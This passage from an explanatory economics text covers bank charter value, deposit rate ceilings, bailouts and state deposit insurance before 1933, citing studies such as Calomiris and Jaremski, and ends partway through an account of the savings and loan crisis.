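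Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, worked out when this argument holds. In their model, a bank chooses every year between a prudent investment and a gamble that is worse on average but pays the owners more if it succeeds. If the gamble fails, the regulator closes the bank. The bank stays prudent if

extra profit this year from gambling ≤ (1 − θ) × δ × V

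where θ is the chance that the gamble succeeds, δ is the value today of a dollar next year, and V is the present value of the bank's profits if it stays prudent. The right-hand side is the future profit that the owners can expect to lose by gambling.

For example, suppose a bank with no capital of its own can either make prudent loans that earn 6 percent for certain or take a gamble. The gamble has an 80 percent chance of earning 10 percent, and otherwise loses so much that the bank closes. The owners value a dollar next year at 90 cents today.

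| Interest paid on deposits | Extra profit this year from gambling, per $100 | Expected loss of future profits, per $100 | Better choice for the owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $2.60 | $5.40 | Prudence |
| 4.4% | $2.88 | $2.88 | Either |
| 5% | $3.00 | $1.80 | Gambling |

Higher deposit rates barely change the immediate gain from gambling, but they greatly reduce the future profits the bank risks losing. If competition drives the deposit rate above 4.4 percent, the bank does better by gambling. A legal ceiling at or below that rate would keep the bank prudent, but depositors would earn less.

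Regulators can also require owners to put in more capital, which has two opposite effects. The owners are more careful because they have more to lose if the gamble fails. But capital is expensive, so a higher requirement also reduces profit in each future year, and therefore the charter value. In the example, the second effect is larger if the owners could earn more than 16 percent on their money elsewhere.

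Hellmann and colleagues concluded that a capital requirement combined with a ceiling on deposit rates could always do better than a capital requirement alone. Suppose banks hold just enough capital to keep them prudent at the going deposit rate. One bank can offer slightly more interest, attract depositors from its competitors and gamble with the larger sum. Without a ceiling, the regulator has to require more capital to prevent this.

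Hellmann and colleagues' basic model leaves out how banks and savers got around the ceilings, which they discuss separately. Banks gave away toasters and umbrellas, offered services below cost and opened extra branches, which used up some of the profit the ceilings were meant to protect. Savers moved to money market funds, which paid market rates. The ceilings also affected borrowers. Koch (2015), in *Deposit Interest Rate Ceilings as Credit Supply Shifters*, used data on individual banks from 1959 onwards and found that growth in lending fell sharply when the ceilings were below market rates.

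Congress voted in 1980 to phase out the ceilings on interest rates for savings and fixed-term deposits by 1986, and in 1982 it let banks offer a new type of account that paid market rates. The ban on paying interest on demand deposits lasted until 2011.

### Did weaker charters make banks riskier?

Michael Keeley ran the best-known test of this theory in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990). Nobody can observe charter value directly, so Keeley compared the market value of a bank's assets with the value recorded in its accounts. Suppose a bank's accounts show assets of 100 and debts of 95, but its shares are worth 8 in total. Investors value the whole bank at 103, so the ratio is 1.03. The extra 3 includes future profits that do not appear in the accounts.

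Competition had been growing since the 1960s, and *Sources of Bank Charter Values* reports that this ratio declined among the large bank holding companies Keeley studied. Keeley found that banks with higher ratios had more capital and paid less interest on large, uninsured deposits, which suggests depositors thought them safer. He concluded that deregulation and competition from other financial companies had reduced charter values and encouraged banks to take the risks that led to the failures of the 1980s. A 1996 study by Rebecca Demsetz, Marc Saidenberg and Philip Strahan also found that banks with more valuable charters took less risk and held more capital.

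These results do not establish whether the low ratios or the risk-taking came first. Bad loans reduce a bank's share price, so some banks may have had low ratios because they had already taken too much risk. The share price also includes the value of the insurance option, which is highest at the riskiest banks.

Park and Peristiani tried to separate the option from charter value. In their model, extra risk changes the owners' wealth by

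chance of failure × (expected shortfall in a failure − charter value)

If a fairly safe bank failed, the shortfall would be small, so its owners would lose more from the failure than they gained from the guarantee. At a very risky bank, the shortfall can exceed the charter value. A bank's market value should therefore fall as it becomes riskier, then rise once the guarantee matters more than the charter.

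Park and Peristiani studied bank holding companies from 1986 to 1992 and estimated that this turning point came when the chance of failure reached about 17 percent a year. Only about 3 percent of the companies were above it. For banks with more loyal depositors, and so presumably more valuable charters, added risk kept lowering market value up to a higher chance of failure, as the theory predicts.

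Most shareholders therefore had reason to want a safer bank even during a wave of failures. The other 3 percent could still do great damage, because the insurer's losses are largest at the banks where owners gain most from taking risks. Share prices measure what owners would gain from risk, but managers may not do what owners want.

The repeal of branching limits complicates Keeley's account. Repeal exposed local banks to more competition, which should have made their lending riskier, but loan losses fell as better-run banks took business from worse ones. Greater competition can make individual bankers less careful while still raising the average quality of bankers across the country.

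Regulation can make charters less valuable. In *Bank Regulation and Risk-Taking Incentives*, González studied 251 banks in 36 countries and found that those under stricter regulation had lower charter values and took more risk. A likely explanation is that, although rules that keep out competitors raise charter value, rules that keep banks out of profitable business reduce it.

The comparison of nineteenth-century towns above and below 6,000 inhabitants is better evidence that protection from competition can make a bank more cautious, because the banks in those towns had no federal deposit insurance to distort the result.

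### The quiet decades

Some economists think banks rarely failed in the decades after the Second World War because their charters were valuable. According to the FDIC, the cost to the insurance fund averaged less than 0.005 percent of insured deposits a year before 1980, then almost 0.16 percent from 1980 to 1991. The country had deposit insurance in both periods, so the guarantee alone cannot explain why losses became more than thirty times as large.

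Deposit ceilings do not fit the dates very well, because market rates were usually below the ceilings for the first three decades. In 1936, banks could pay up to 2.5 percent on savings deposits, while short-term government debt usually yielded less than 0.25 percent. By 1955 that yield had risen to only 1.75 percent and the ceiling was still 2.5 percent, according to Federal Reserve History. Since banks had little reason to pay more than the ceilings allowed, the ceilings cannot have added much to their profits. The ban on interest on demand deposits was probably more valuable to banks by 1955, since a bank could earn 1.75 percent on money that cost it only the services it gave depositors.

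The theory that limits on new banks kept failures rare fits the early decades better. But failures stayed rare for more than a decade after the Comptroller relaxed those limits in the early 1960s. This delay does not disprove the theory, since new banks may have needed years to win customers from old ones, but it makes the theory hard to test by dates alone.

There are simpler explanations for the 1940s. Banks helped finance the war, and by the end of 1945 government bonds made up 57 percent of their assets, according to the FDIC. Hardly any loans went bad during the war. The bank failures of 1921 to 1933 had also removed thousands of weak banks, so those that remained were probably stronger than the average bank before the failures.

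In the 1950s banks lent more, but they wrote off well under 0.1 percent of their loans a year. At that rate, the small bank described earlier, with 75 in loans and 5 in capital, could cover its losses for more than sixty years without earning anything. The FDIC attributes the low losses to conservative banking and a strong economy with short, mild recessions. Supervisors were also strict.

The charter-value theory predicts conservative banking, so low losses are consistent with it. But mild recessions would have kept losses low even if bankers had been reckless. Separating the two explanations would require comparing banks that faced the same economy but different amounts of competition, and national totals do not allow that comparison.

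Charter value probably helped keep the failure rate low, especially from the 1950s on, but it was not the main reason so few banks failed in the 1940s. In the 1980s banks faced stronger competition just as high interest rates and falls in oil and farmland prices were hurting their borrowers. Owners with less to lose may have made the banks' losses worse, but many banks would have been in trouble anyway.

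### When a promised rescue reduces risk

A guarantee can make a bank more valuable to its owners, which sometimes makes them more careful. Cordella, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2016), in *Government Guarantees, Transparency, and Bank Risk-taking*, model a bank that can make its loans safer by monitoring them more closely. If creditors can see how closely the bank monitors its loans, they charge a careful bank less interest, and a guarantee removes that reward for care. If they can't, a careful bank pays the same interest as a careless one, and a guarantee lowers the interest for both. The owners then keep more profit if the loans succeed, so they have more reason to monitor them.

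A full guarantee can make the same bank's loans more or less likely to succeed, depending on whether creditors can see the bank's effort. In an example with numbers chosen only to satisfy the model's conditions, the guarantee lowers the chance of success from 97 to 81 percent if every creditor can see the effort, and raises it from 75 to 81 percent if none can. Before federal insurance, depositors seem to have reacted late to public signs of trouble, so the case where creditors can't see the effort may be more realistic than critics of insurance assume.

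In Cordella and colleagues' model, rescuing shareholders always increases risk-taking, because shareholders decide how much risk the bank takes. If the bank can choose how much capital to hold, a guarantee leads it to hold less, which also increases risk. The favourable result therefore depends on regulators enforcing a capital requirement.

Cordella and Levy Yeyati (2003), in *Bank bailouts*, considered a different promise, to rescue banks only after a bad shock to the whole economy. A bank's owners may see little point in protecting future profits that a national crisis could wipe out anyway. Promising a rescue in such a crisis makes those profits more secure, so the owners have more to lose from a reckless loan.

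Suppose the bank in the deposit example pays 4 percent on deposits, and each year there is a 10 percent chance of a national crisis that closes even a prudent bank after it has paid out that year's profits. In the table, a rescue lets the owners keep the bank.

| Government policy | Value to owners of staying prudent, per $100 of deposits | Value to owners of gambling, per $100 of deposits |
|---|---|---|
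| No rescue | $10.50 | $13.60 |
| Rescue only after a national crisis | $20.00 | $17.10 |
| Rescue after any failure | $20.00 | $48.00 |

If the government offers no rescue, the bank's owners do better by gambling. If it promises to save the bank only from a national crisis, they do better by being prudent. If it will also save them from their own bad bets, gambling becomes far more attractive than before.

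The government has to commit itself in advance, as Levy Yeyati and Cordella (1999) stressed in an earlier version of their paper. They found that the gain from making survival more valuable, which they called the "value effect", could outweigh the moral hazard. *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance* (Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski, 2014) similarly concluded that rescues that protect a bank from the failure of others can encourage caution when the danger of contagion is high and the owners gain little from the rescue itself.

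In practice, a government will find it hard to limit rescues to banks hurt by events outside their control. A national fall in house prices is outside any one bank's control, but each bank decides how much to lend on houses. If bank owners expect a rescue whenever many banks are in trouble together, they have reason to make the same loans as other banks. The promise of rescue could then make a national crisis more likely.

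## State deposit insurance before 1933

Fourteen American states insured bank notes or deposits before the federal government did. The eight programs that started after 1907 are close to a natural experiment, because insured state banks competed with uninsured national banks in the same towns and lent to the same farmers. If a guarantee encourages risk, the insured banks should have changed in ways the uninsured ones did not.

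### New York's Safety Fund

New York started the first state deposit insurance system in 1829. Every bank that received or renewed a charter had to pay 0.5 percent of its capital into the Safety Fund each year until it had paid 3 percent, and the fund was meant to cover the debts of members that failed. A bank's payments did not rise if it issued more notes or made worse loans. Several members failed in the early 1840s, and their debts used up the fund.

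Calomiris and White (1994), in *The Origins of Federal Deposit Insurance*, blame the design that New York's fund shared with those in Vermont and Michigan. Each system had many members, each liable for only a small part of any loss, so banks had little reason to watch one another, and state officials supervised them weakly. Sound banks could also stay out, as in New York, where from 1838 a banker could avoid the fund by opening under the free banking law. Smaller systems in Indiana, Ohio and Iowa, whose members had the power to police one another, suffered almost no losses.

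### The eight systems after 1907

The panic of 1907 revived interest in deposit insurance, mostly in farm states with many small unit banks. Country bankers supported it, but larger city banks opposed it because they expected to pay for losses on other banks' farm loans. Federal officials ruled that national banks could not join the state programs.

| State | Law took effect | Rule for state banks |
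|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | 1908 | Compulsory |
| Kansas | 1909 | Voluntary; at least 35 percent stayed out |
| Texas | 1909 | Join the fund or post a bond; 9 percent chose the bond |
| Nebraska | 1911 | Compulsory |
| Mississippi | 1914 | Compulsory |
| South Dakota | 1916 | Compulsory |
| Washington | 1917 | Voluntary; more than 60 percent stayed out |
| North Dakota | 1918 | Compulsory |

Premiums were low and did not vary with risk. Kansas normally charged 0.05 percent of deposits a year and could charge up to 0.25 percent if its fund ran short (Davison and Ramirez 2021, *Kansas' Experiment with Private Deposit Insurance*). When state banks failed in the farm states in the 1920s, their assets typically fell 40 percent short of their deposits. If all banks were the same size and failures caused losses at that rate, the normal premium would cover one failure a year among 800 banks, and the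 maximum would cover one among 160. In South Dakota, about one bank in 13 suspended business each year from 1921 to 1929.

No state government guaranteed its insurance fund. When a fund ran out of money, officials issued warrants, which were promises to pay out of the premiums that surviving banks would owe. A sound bank could avoid those premiums by switching to a national charter. *Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2016) reports that 5.5 percent of state banks in the insured states did so from 1920 to 1929, compared with 0.7 percent in neighbouring states. In Oklahoma the figure was 20 percent, though some of those banks switched after the fund had closed. The converting banks had about twice as much capital as the average state bank, so their departure left a weaker group to pay for the failures.

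Washington's system collapsed first, in 1921, after the failure of one of its largest members, the Scandinavian American Bank of Seattle. Oklahoma ended its system in 1923. Texas repealed its law in 1927 and was the only one of the eight states where insured depositors lost nothing. Kansas's system lasted until 1929, although a court had by then let member banks escape liability for the fund's debts by forfeiting the bonds they had posted. The last systems closed in 1930.

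These endings prove that the funds were too small, but not that insurance made banks riskier, because the collapse in farm prices would have ruined many of the same banks anyway.

### Insured and uninsured banks side by side

To separate the effect of insurance from that of farming, Calomiris and Jaremski collected the balance sheets of 9,027 state banks and 1,925 national banks at two-year intervals from 1900 to 1920. They compared Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, three insured states that published enough figures, with Iowa, Louisiana, Minnesota, Missouri and Montana.

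Like Jayaratne and Strahan in their study of branching, Calomiris and Jaremski used states that kept their old rules as a comparison. They also allowed for the possibility that state banks were growing faster than national banks throughout the region. They modelled each outcome, such as a bank's deposits, as

β₁ (if insurance is in force in the bank's state) + β₂ (if the bank itself is insured) + β₃ (if it is a state bank in or next to a state with insurance) + lasting difference of that bank + effect of that year + local conditions + chance

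Only β₁ applies to an uninsured national bank in Nebraska, and only β₃ applies to a state bank across the border in Iowa. All three coefficients apply to an insured Nebraska bank, so β₂ measures the change due to insurance after allowing for the other two.

| | β₁: all banks in an insured state | β₃: state banks in the region | β₂: insured banks | Total for an insured bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
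| Deposits (approximate) | −13.8% | −1.4% | +30.8% | +15.6% |
| Loans (approximate) | −6.5% | +6.8% | +24.9% | +25.2% |
| Cash, share of assets | +4.2 points | −3.2 points | −3.5 points | −2.5 points |
| Capital, share of assets | +2.1 points | +1.5 points | −2.6 points | +1.0 point |

Much of the insured banks' growth came from national banks in the same states. The average national bank in these states lost about $23,200 of deposits, and the average insured bank gained about $10,600. The region had nearly three state banks for every national one, so the national banks' total losses equalled roughly three-quarters of the insured banks' total gains. Total lending rose by more than total deposits because the insured banks lent out a larger share of their deposits. Small insured banks gained most, with those in the bottom quarter by capital attracting about 17 percent more deposits than larger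 ones.

The timing of the laws helps test whether local prosperity produced both the laws and the growth of state banks. If it did, that growth should have begun around 1909, when Nebraska and South Dakota passed insurance laws that never came into operation. South Dakota's required a minimum number of members and did not get them. State banks pulled clearly ahead of national banks only after a second law put insurance into force, in 1911 in Nebraska and 1916 in South Dakota. Calomiris and Jaremski also found no difference in growth between future insured states and their neighbours from 1900 to 1908, although their estimates for those years are too imprecise to rule one out. Results from counties along state borders, where farming conditions were nearly identical, were similar to the main ones.

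The evidence on deposits is stronger than the evidence on risk. Insured banks' capital fell by 2.6 points relative to what changes at other banks would predict, but mostly because capital rose at national banks in the same states. Compared with state banks in neighbouring states, insured banks had only half a point less capital (2.1 − 2.6) and slightly more cash (4.2 − 3.5). Calomiris and Jaremski suggest that the national banks were protecting themselves as lending grew more dangerous. If so, insured banks took more risk by not doing the same. But insurance itself may have raised the national banks' capital ratios by drawing away their deposits, since losing deposits automatically raises a bank's capital as a share of its assets. In that case, the national banks are a poor guide to what insured banks would have done without insurance.

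Deposit insurance had a larger effect where banks had a tempting risk to take. Calomiris and Jaremski used each county's crops in 1910 and yearly national prices to measure how much the wartime boom had raised the value of its harvest. Insured banks expanded most, and cut their cash and capital most, in the counties that gained most from the boom. These differences between counties account for between one-third and two-thirds of the measured effects of insurance. A study of the same laws using data only up to 1914 would have found much less cause for concern, particularly in cash holdings.

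Depositors' behaviour helps explain how insured banks could do this. Among uninsured state banks, those with more loans or more foreclosed property tended to attract fewer deposits over the next two years. An extra percentage point of assets in foreclosed property, a sign of past bad loans, was followed by deposit growth about 1.8 percent lower. Insured banks showed no such effect. Depositors at both kinds of bank still favoured high capital. An extra percentage point in the capital ratio was followed by about 4.4 percent more deposit growth at uninsured banks and 3.6 percent more at insured ones. Some of that link is arithmetic, since a bank with few deposits has a high capital ratio and plenty of room to grow. The results suggest that uninsured depositors took some account of risk, even if they often reacted too late to avoid losses.

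The individual bank data end in 1920, so they cannot be used to count how many of these banks failed. In statewide totals, the insured banks had lost their lead in deposits by 1922 and fallen behind by 1926. For failures, Calomiris and Jaremski rely on other studies, including one by Linda Hooks and Kenneth Robinson (2002), which found that insured banks in Texas failed more often than uninsured ones.

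Felipe Aldunate disagreed in a 2015 paper that compared three pairs of neighbouring states just before and after insurance began. He found faster deposit growth at insured banks but no effect on risk-taking or failure. Calomiris and Jaremski (2019) reply, in the version of their study published in the *Journal of Finance*, that his sample was small and mostly from the war years, when state banks were booming across the region. Both studies found that insurance moved deposits into insured banks.

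### Which Kansas banks joined

Kansas let each state bank decide whether to join the insurance fund. Insured banks may be riskier because insurance changed them, or because risky banks were more eager to join, which economists call adverse selection. Calomiris and Jaremski give figures for state banks inside and outside the fund that help distinguish between these explanations.

| Capital as a share of assets | Banks that joined | Banks that stayed out | Gap |
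|---|---|---|---|
| 1908, before insurance | 22.45% | 25.10% | 2.65 points |
| 1920 | 12.95% | 16.95% | 4.00 points |

Two-thirds of the gap in 1920 therefore existed before the fund opened, which suggests adverse selection. The other 1.35 points appeared afterwards. Calomiris and Jaremski attribute a similar amount, 1.5 points, to insurance when they compare Kansas state banks only with one another and control for each bank's lasting characteristics. Using the same method, they estimate that insurance raised deposits by about 12 percent and loans by about 9 percent, with no clear effect on cash.

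Insured banks in Kansas also failed more often in the 1920s, as David Wheelock found in 1992 and Wheelock and Paul Wilson confirmed in 1995. In another 1995 study, Wheelock and Subal Kumbhakar concluded both that weaker banks were more likely to join the insurance system and that membership then encouraged them to take more risk.

Deposits grew less in response to insurance in Kansas, where membership was voluntary, than in Nebraska or South Dakota, where it was compulsory. Calomiris and Jaremski think this was because safe banks in Kansas could avoid subsidising risky ones by staying out of the fund. Voluntary membership limits the subsidy, but it also leaves the fund insuring the banks most likely to fail.

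In 1909, national bankers in Kansas who feared losing customers to insured state banks founded a private deposit insurer, the Bankers Deposit Guaranty and Surety Company. It hired accountants to examine applicants and charged 0.05 percent on deposits up to the amount of a bank's capital and surplus (profits it had kept), and 0.10 percent on anything above that. Unlike the state fund, it therefore charged a higher average rate to a bank with little capital relative to its deposits.

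The state insurance superintendent refused to license the company, partly because it would not hold its members to the state fund's 3 percent limit on deposit interest. One banker in the state fund complained that a good client had moved $16,000 to a national bank across the street that paid 4 percent. That December, the Kansas Supreme Court ordered the superintendent to issue the licence.

By 1919, 105 of the state's 267 national banks were members of the company, and they held almost half of the state's national bank assets. Davison and Ramirez found that members were no more likely than other national banks to fail in later years. Membership did not attract deposits either. Smaller members had capital ratios 12 to 18 percent lower than those of similar non-members, so private insurance may also have encouraged some risk-taking. The company's apparent safety means little, because it stopped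 insuring deposits in 1922, before the worst of the farm crisis.

Many studies treat national banks as uninsured, but at times about half of those in Kansas had private cover from the company. This weakens the comparisons with national banks in *Stealing Deposits*, but not the comparison that uses only Kansas state banks. That comparison found smaller effects than the full sample, and it is probably more trustworthy for Kansas.

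### Fewer runs, more mismanagement

These studies all concentrate on what insurance cost. Chung and Richardson (2006), in *Deposit Insurance and the Composition of Bank Suspensions in Developing Economies*, looked for evidence that it had also reduced runs. They used records from the archives of the Federal Reserve Board, which in 1930 had tried to find out why each bank that suspended business in the previous decade had done so. Its staff sent forms through the regional Reserve Banks to state regulators, and the regulators consulted the examiners and receivers who had dealt with each bank.

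Chung and Richardson sorted the causes into runs, mismanagement and everything else. When the records gave several causes for one bank, they counted a primary cause four times as heavily as a secondary one. Their figures for suspensions of state banks, after allowing for local conditions and leaving out the last full year of each insurance system, are roughly as follows:

| Cause of suspension | States without insurance | States with insurance |
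|---|---|---|
| Runs | 9.1% | 5.0% |
| Mismanagement | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| Other causes | 47.0% | 48.3% |

Insurance cut the share of suspensions caused by runs by almost half, but runs had caused few suspensions to begin with. A system that stopped every run and encouraged no extra risk would have prevented less than a tenth of suspensions. That is near the bottom of the 8 to 22 percent range suggested by the records of national banks that failed before 1935.

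From 1909 to 1929, about 5.3 percent of state banks suspended each year in states with deposit insurance, compared with 3.7 percent in other states. When Chung and Richardson controlled for local hardship, measured by the suspension rate of national banks in the same state, the estimated effect of insurance fell by four-fifths. The remaining effect came from a surge in suspensions in the year before each state gave up its system. In other years, they found no difference between insured and uninsured states. They also found no difference between voluntary and compulsory systems, but they counted South Dakota's as voluntary, which makes that comparison hard to interpret.

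How much this helps the case for insurance depends on how the final year is counted. States often abandoned insurance because many banks had failed, so counting that year in full could attribute to insurance failures that a farm crisis caused. But bad loans take years to ruin a bank. If insurance let weak banks keep attracting deposits through the early 1920s, the failures it caused would be concentrated at the end, and leaving out the final year would hide them. Chung and Richardson acknowledge that a build-up of bad debt may explain the surge in failures. They also note that neighbouring states without insurance suffered similar economic shocks without comparable panics, which suggests that insurance caused the final crises or made them worse.

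Runs also returned in that last year. Depositors could see that the fund was nearly empty and that nobody had promised to refill it, so they had the same reason to withdraw their money quickly as depositors at an uninsured bank.

### Why Congress insured deposits in 1933

Congress knew this history. The American Bankers Association published a detailed study of the failed state systems in 1933 as part of its campaign against federal deposit insurance. Franklin Roosevelt, his Treasury secretary and Senator Carter Glass, the most influential Democrat on banking, also opposed it. Calomiris and White set out to explain why Congress passed it anyway.

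Members of Congress had introduced 150 bills for federal deposit insurance since 1886, and 147 of them had died in committee. The only one to reach a recorded vote, in December 1913, passed the Senate by 54 to 34 and lost in the House by 295 to 59. In the twentieth century, most sponsors came from states with small, fragile unit banks. Representatives of states that had tried their own deposit insurance introduced 55 of the 95 bills from 1907 to 1931. A national system with a single premium would have made safer banks elsewhere share the cost of failures in those states. Banks in safer states resisted, and the resistance grew as more states allowed branching in the 1920s.

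The Depression turned a dispute among bankers into a public issue. Depositors all over the country had lost money, and Senate hearings into the conduct of Wall Street bankers encouraged people to blame the largest banks. Henry Steagall of Alabama, the chairman of the House banking committee, wanted deposit insurance so that unit banks could survive. Glass wanted to separate ordinary banking from dealing in securities. Each had blocked the other's bills until 1933, when they made a bargain that included both measures. Glass also got a ban on interest on demand deposits.

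Against the objection that insurance would encourage recklessness, Steagall argued that cover would be limited and that a national fund could spread its risks across farming and industry, which no single state could do. The original plan for permanent insurance would have covered all of a depositor's first $10,000, 75 percent of the next $40,000 and 50 percent of anything above that, so large depositors would still have had some reason to watch their banks.

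Senator Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan, where Detroit's largest banks had closed, persuaded the Senate to add a temporary fund that would start sooner. Roosevelt signed the Banking Act, which created the FDIC, on 16 June 1933, and the temporary fund opened on 1 January 1934. It covered each depositor up to $2,500, which protected 97 percent of depositors in full but only 24 percent of deposits by value. Congress raised the limit to $5,000 later that year. The graduated plan never took effect. The Banking Act of 1935 made insurance permanent, with full cover up to $5,000, and charged every insured bank one-twelfth of 1 percent of its deposits a year, regardless of its risk.

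Supporters of deposit insurance at the time argued that it had reduced runs in the states that tried it, so a national system would prevent future panics. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz later gave federal insurance much of the credit for the stability of American banking after 1933. But insurance did not end the panic of that year. Roosevelt closed all the banks in March, and officials let those they judged sound reopen. About 11,900 had permission to operate by the middle of the month, more than nine months before federal insurance began. Another 5,400 were still closed, and more than 2,000 of those never reopened as independent banks.

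Calomiris and White also stress that Congress could instead have made banks safer by allowing them to open branches across the country. Federal insurance removed much of the pressure for that reform and kept unit banks in business for decades longer. They argue that the law passed because Steagall and his allies won over the public, and that it most clearly benefited small depositors and small rural banks. Large city banks and their wealthier customers paid for much of it, because banks owed premiums on all their deposits, including those above the insured limit.

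This explains why Congress chose insurance, but a law that special interests wanted can still prevent panics. Unlike the state systems, federal insurance got its first capital from the Treasury and the Federal Reserve Banks, and Congress could provide more if the fund ran out. Depositors therefore had much less reason to run when many banks were failing at once.

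## The savings and loan crisis

In 1934 Congress gave thrifts their own deposit insurer, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), and put it under the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which also chartered federal savings and loans and promoted home lending. The FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking* counts only 143 thrift failures in the 45 years before 1980, at a total cost of $306 million. About 1,300 thrifts failed over the next fifteen years. The losses came to more than $150 billion, and taxpayers paid most of them.

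### Thirty-year loans and short-term deposits

A typical thrift in the 1970s took savings that customers could withdraw at once or within a few months, and lent the money for up to thirty years at a fixed rate. Federal rules encouraged this by keeping thrifts mostly to home loans and, until 1981, giving federal thrifts little freedom to offer adjustable-rate mortgages. The business was profitable while short-term rates stayed low. Ceilings on deposit interest also helped, but by the late 1970s savers could escape them by moving to money market funds.

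In October 1979 the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply to stop inflation. The yield on three-month government debt rose from an average of about 7 percent in 1978 to 14 percent in 1981, and rates on new mortgages passed 18 percent that autumn. Thrifts had to pay savers more while their existing loans still earned the old rates.

Suppose a thrift has deposits of 95 and capital of 5, like the bank described earlier, but all 100 of its assets are mortgages that pay an average of 9 percent. Its running costs are 1.5 a year.

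| Average rate paid on deposits | Interest received | Interest paid | Profit or loss after running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 9.0 | 5.7 | +1.8 |
| 8% | 9.0 | 7.6 | −0.1 |
| 11% | 9.0 | 10.5 | −3.0 |

At 11 percent, the thrift uses up its capital in about twenty months. Measured at market value, it is insolvent long before that, because old mortgages lose value when rates rise, just as old bonds do. The next table shows the market value of a new $100 thirty-year mortgage at 8 percent after rates rise. The last column assumes that the borrower moves and repays early, as most do.

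| Market rate on mortgages | Value if the loan runs for 30 years | Value if the borrower repays after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | $100 | $100 |
| 10% | $84 | $88 |
| 12% | $71 | $78 |
| 14% | $62 | $69 |

A rise of two percentage points in interest rates is enough to cause a thrift with capital of 5 percent of assets to lose twice that capital. George Akerlof and Paul Romer's *Looting* (1993) puts the industry's shortfall at more than $100 billion, about a sixth of its assets. Thrifts' accounts did not show this shortfall because they recorded mortgages at face value. Even so, the industry lost $8.7 billion in 1981 and 1982, after a profit of $0.8 billion in 1980.

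### The laws of 1980 and 1982

The government changed the rules so that thrifts could stay open, rather than let the insurance fund fail or cover its losses with taxes. At the end of 1982, 415 thrifts with $220 billion in assets were insolvent, not counting intangible assets. A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but FSLIC had only $6.3 billion. Many officials thought that the losses existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell. The Reagan administration also opposed spending public money on thrifts and did not want to alarm people by closing hundreds of them.

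Congress began to change the rules before Reagan took office. The Depository Institutions Deregulation and Monetary Control Act of 1980 started to phase out the ceilings on deposit interest so that thrifts could compete with money market funds. This stopped savers from leaving, but it also raised what thrifts paid for deposits while most of their income was fixed.

The same law raised the insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000. William Seidman, a later FDIC chairman, wrote that negotiators agreed to the increase at a late-night meeting without the usual scrutiny. But a 2000 FDIC history of the limit shows that senators had already discussed the idea in October 1979, and that the Federal Reserve supported it. The FDIC's chairman suggested $60,000, which would have kept up with inflation since 1974, but said he could accept $100,000 if banks got smaller refunds on their premiums. One Senate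 supporter said the increase would mean "no additional cost to the insurance fund".

Brokers could now divide $1 million into ten fully insured deposits and place them with whichever thrifts paid most, so a thrift no longer needed local savers to grow. In 1984 the Bank Board and the FDIC tried to limit insurance on brokered deposits to $100,000 per broker at each institution, but a court struck the rule down.

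Congress also let thrifts make riskier loans. The 1980 law gave federal thrifts more scope to finance buying and developing land. The Garn–St Germain Act of 1982 let them lend more to businesses and removed the legal limit on the size of a loan relative to the property's value. A thrift could now lend a developer the full appraised value of a project, and the developer could walk away at no cost if the project failed. Congress wanted to make thrifts less dependent on fixed-rate mortgages. Economists had recommended similar changes for a decade, but together with stronger supervision and deposit insurance reform, which Congress left out.

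State governments then competed for charters, as they had before 1921. After many of California's largest thrifts switched to federal charters, the state began in January 1983 to let its remaining state-chartered thrifts invest as much as they liked in property. Texas and Florida also had very permissive laws. The federal fund insured state-chartered thrifts too, so these states could attract thrifts with loose rules without bearing most of the resulting losses.

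### Capital on paper

The Bank Board meanwhile reduced the capital that thrifts had to hold from 5 percent of insured deposits to 4 percent in November 1980 and 3 percent in January 1982. A new thrift had twenty years to reach the minimum, so in its first year it needed only a twentieth of 3 percent, or 0.15 percent. A founder with $2 million could build a thrift of $1.3 billion by the end of that year. It would have $0.15 of capital for every $100 of assets, compared with $5 for the bank in the small example.

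Other rules let thrifts report capital they did not have. A thrift that sold a mortgage at a loss could spread the loss over ten years and count the still-unreported part as an asset. It could also count a rise in the appraised value of its offices as capital.

The most important change concerned goodwill, the intangible asset that a buyer records when it pays more for a company than the company's other assets are worth after debts. In an example from Akerlof and Romer, scaled down here, an insolvent thrift has mortgages with a face value of 100 and a market value of 75, and owes depositors 95. A second thrift takes it over for nothing. The buyer has taken on a net debt of 20, but it records goodwill of 20 as an asset, so the insolvency no longer appears in the accounts.

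The purchase could even increase the buyer's reported profit. The mortgages' face value exceeded their market value by 25, and accountants let the buyer count that difference as income over the life of the loans, about seven years. The buyer had to write off the goodwill as an expense, but in 1982 the Bank Board let it spread that expense over forty years instead of ten.

| Yearly effect on the buyer's reported profit, first seven years | Goodwill written off over 10 years | Goodwill written off over 40 years |
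|---|---|---|
| Discount on mortgages counted as income | +3.6 | +3.6 |
| Goodwill written off | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| Interest at 10 percent on the net debt of 20 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Total | −0.4 | +1.1 |

The extra profit disappeared after seven years, but by then the owners could have paid it to themselves as dividends. Such a merger also let the Bank Board remove an insolvent thrift from its list at no cost to the fund. Thrifts booked about $15 billion of goodwill in 1982 alone. By the end of 1983, goodwill made up two-thirds of the capital they reported under the Bank Board's rules. Excluding goodwill and other intangible assets, the industry's capital had fallen from 5.3 percent of assets in 1980 to 0.4 percent.

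In April 1982 the Bank Board also made it easier to own a thrift. A federally chartered thrift that issued stock had previously needed at least 400 shareholders, most of them local, and none could hold more than 10 percent. Now one person could own the whole thrift and pay for it with land instead of cash. Property developers bought or founded thrifts, which could lend to the property industry.

### Why insolvent thrifts stayed open

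Low standards and generous accounting allowed the Bank Board to leave hundreds of insolvent thrifts in business. The table, which uses FDIC figures, counts a thrift as insolvent if its debts exceeded its assets, excluding goodwill and other intangibles.

| End of year | Insolvent thrifts | Their assets | FSLIC's reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 43 | $0.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 1982 | 415 | $220 billion | $6.3 billion |
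| 1984 | 695 | $360 billion | $5.6 billion |
| 1986 | 672 | $343 billion | −$6.3 billion |
| 1988 | 508 | $297 billion | −$75.0 billion |

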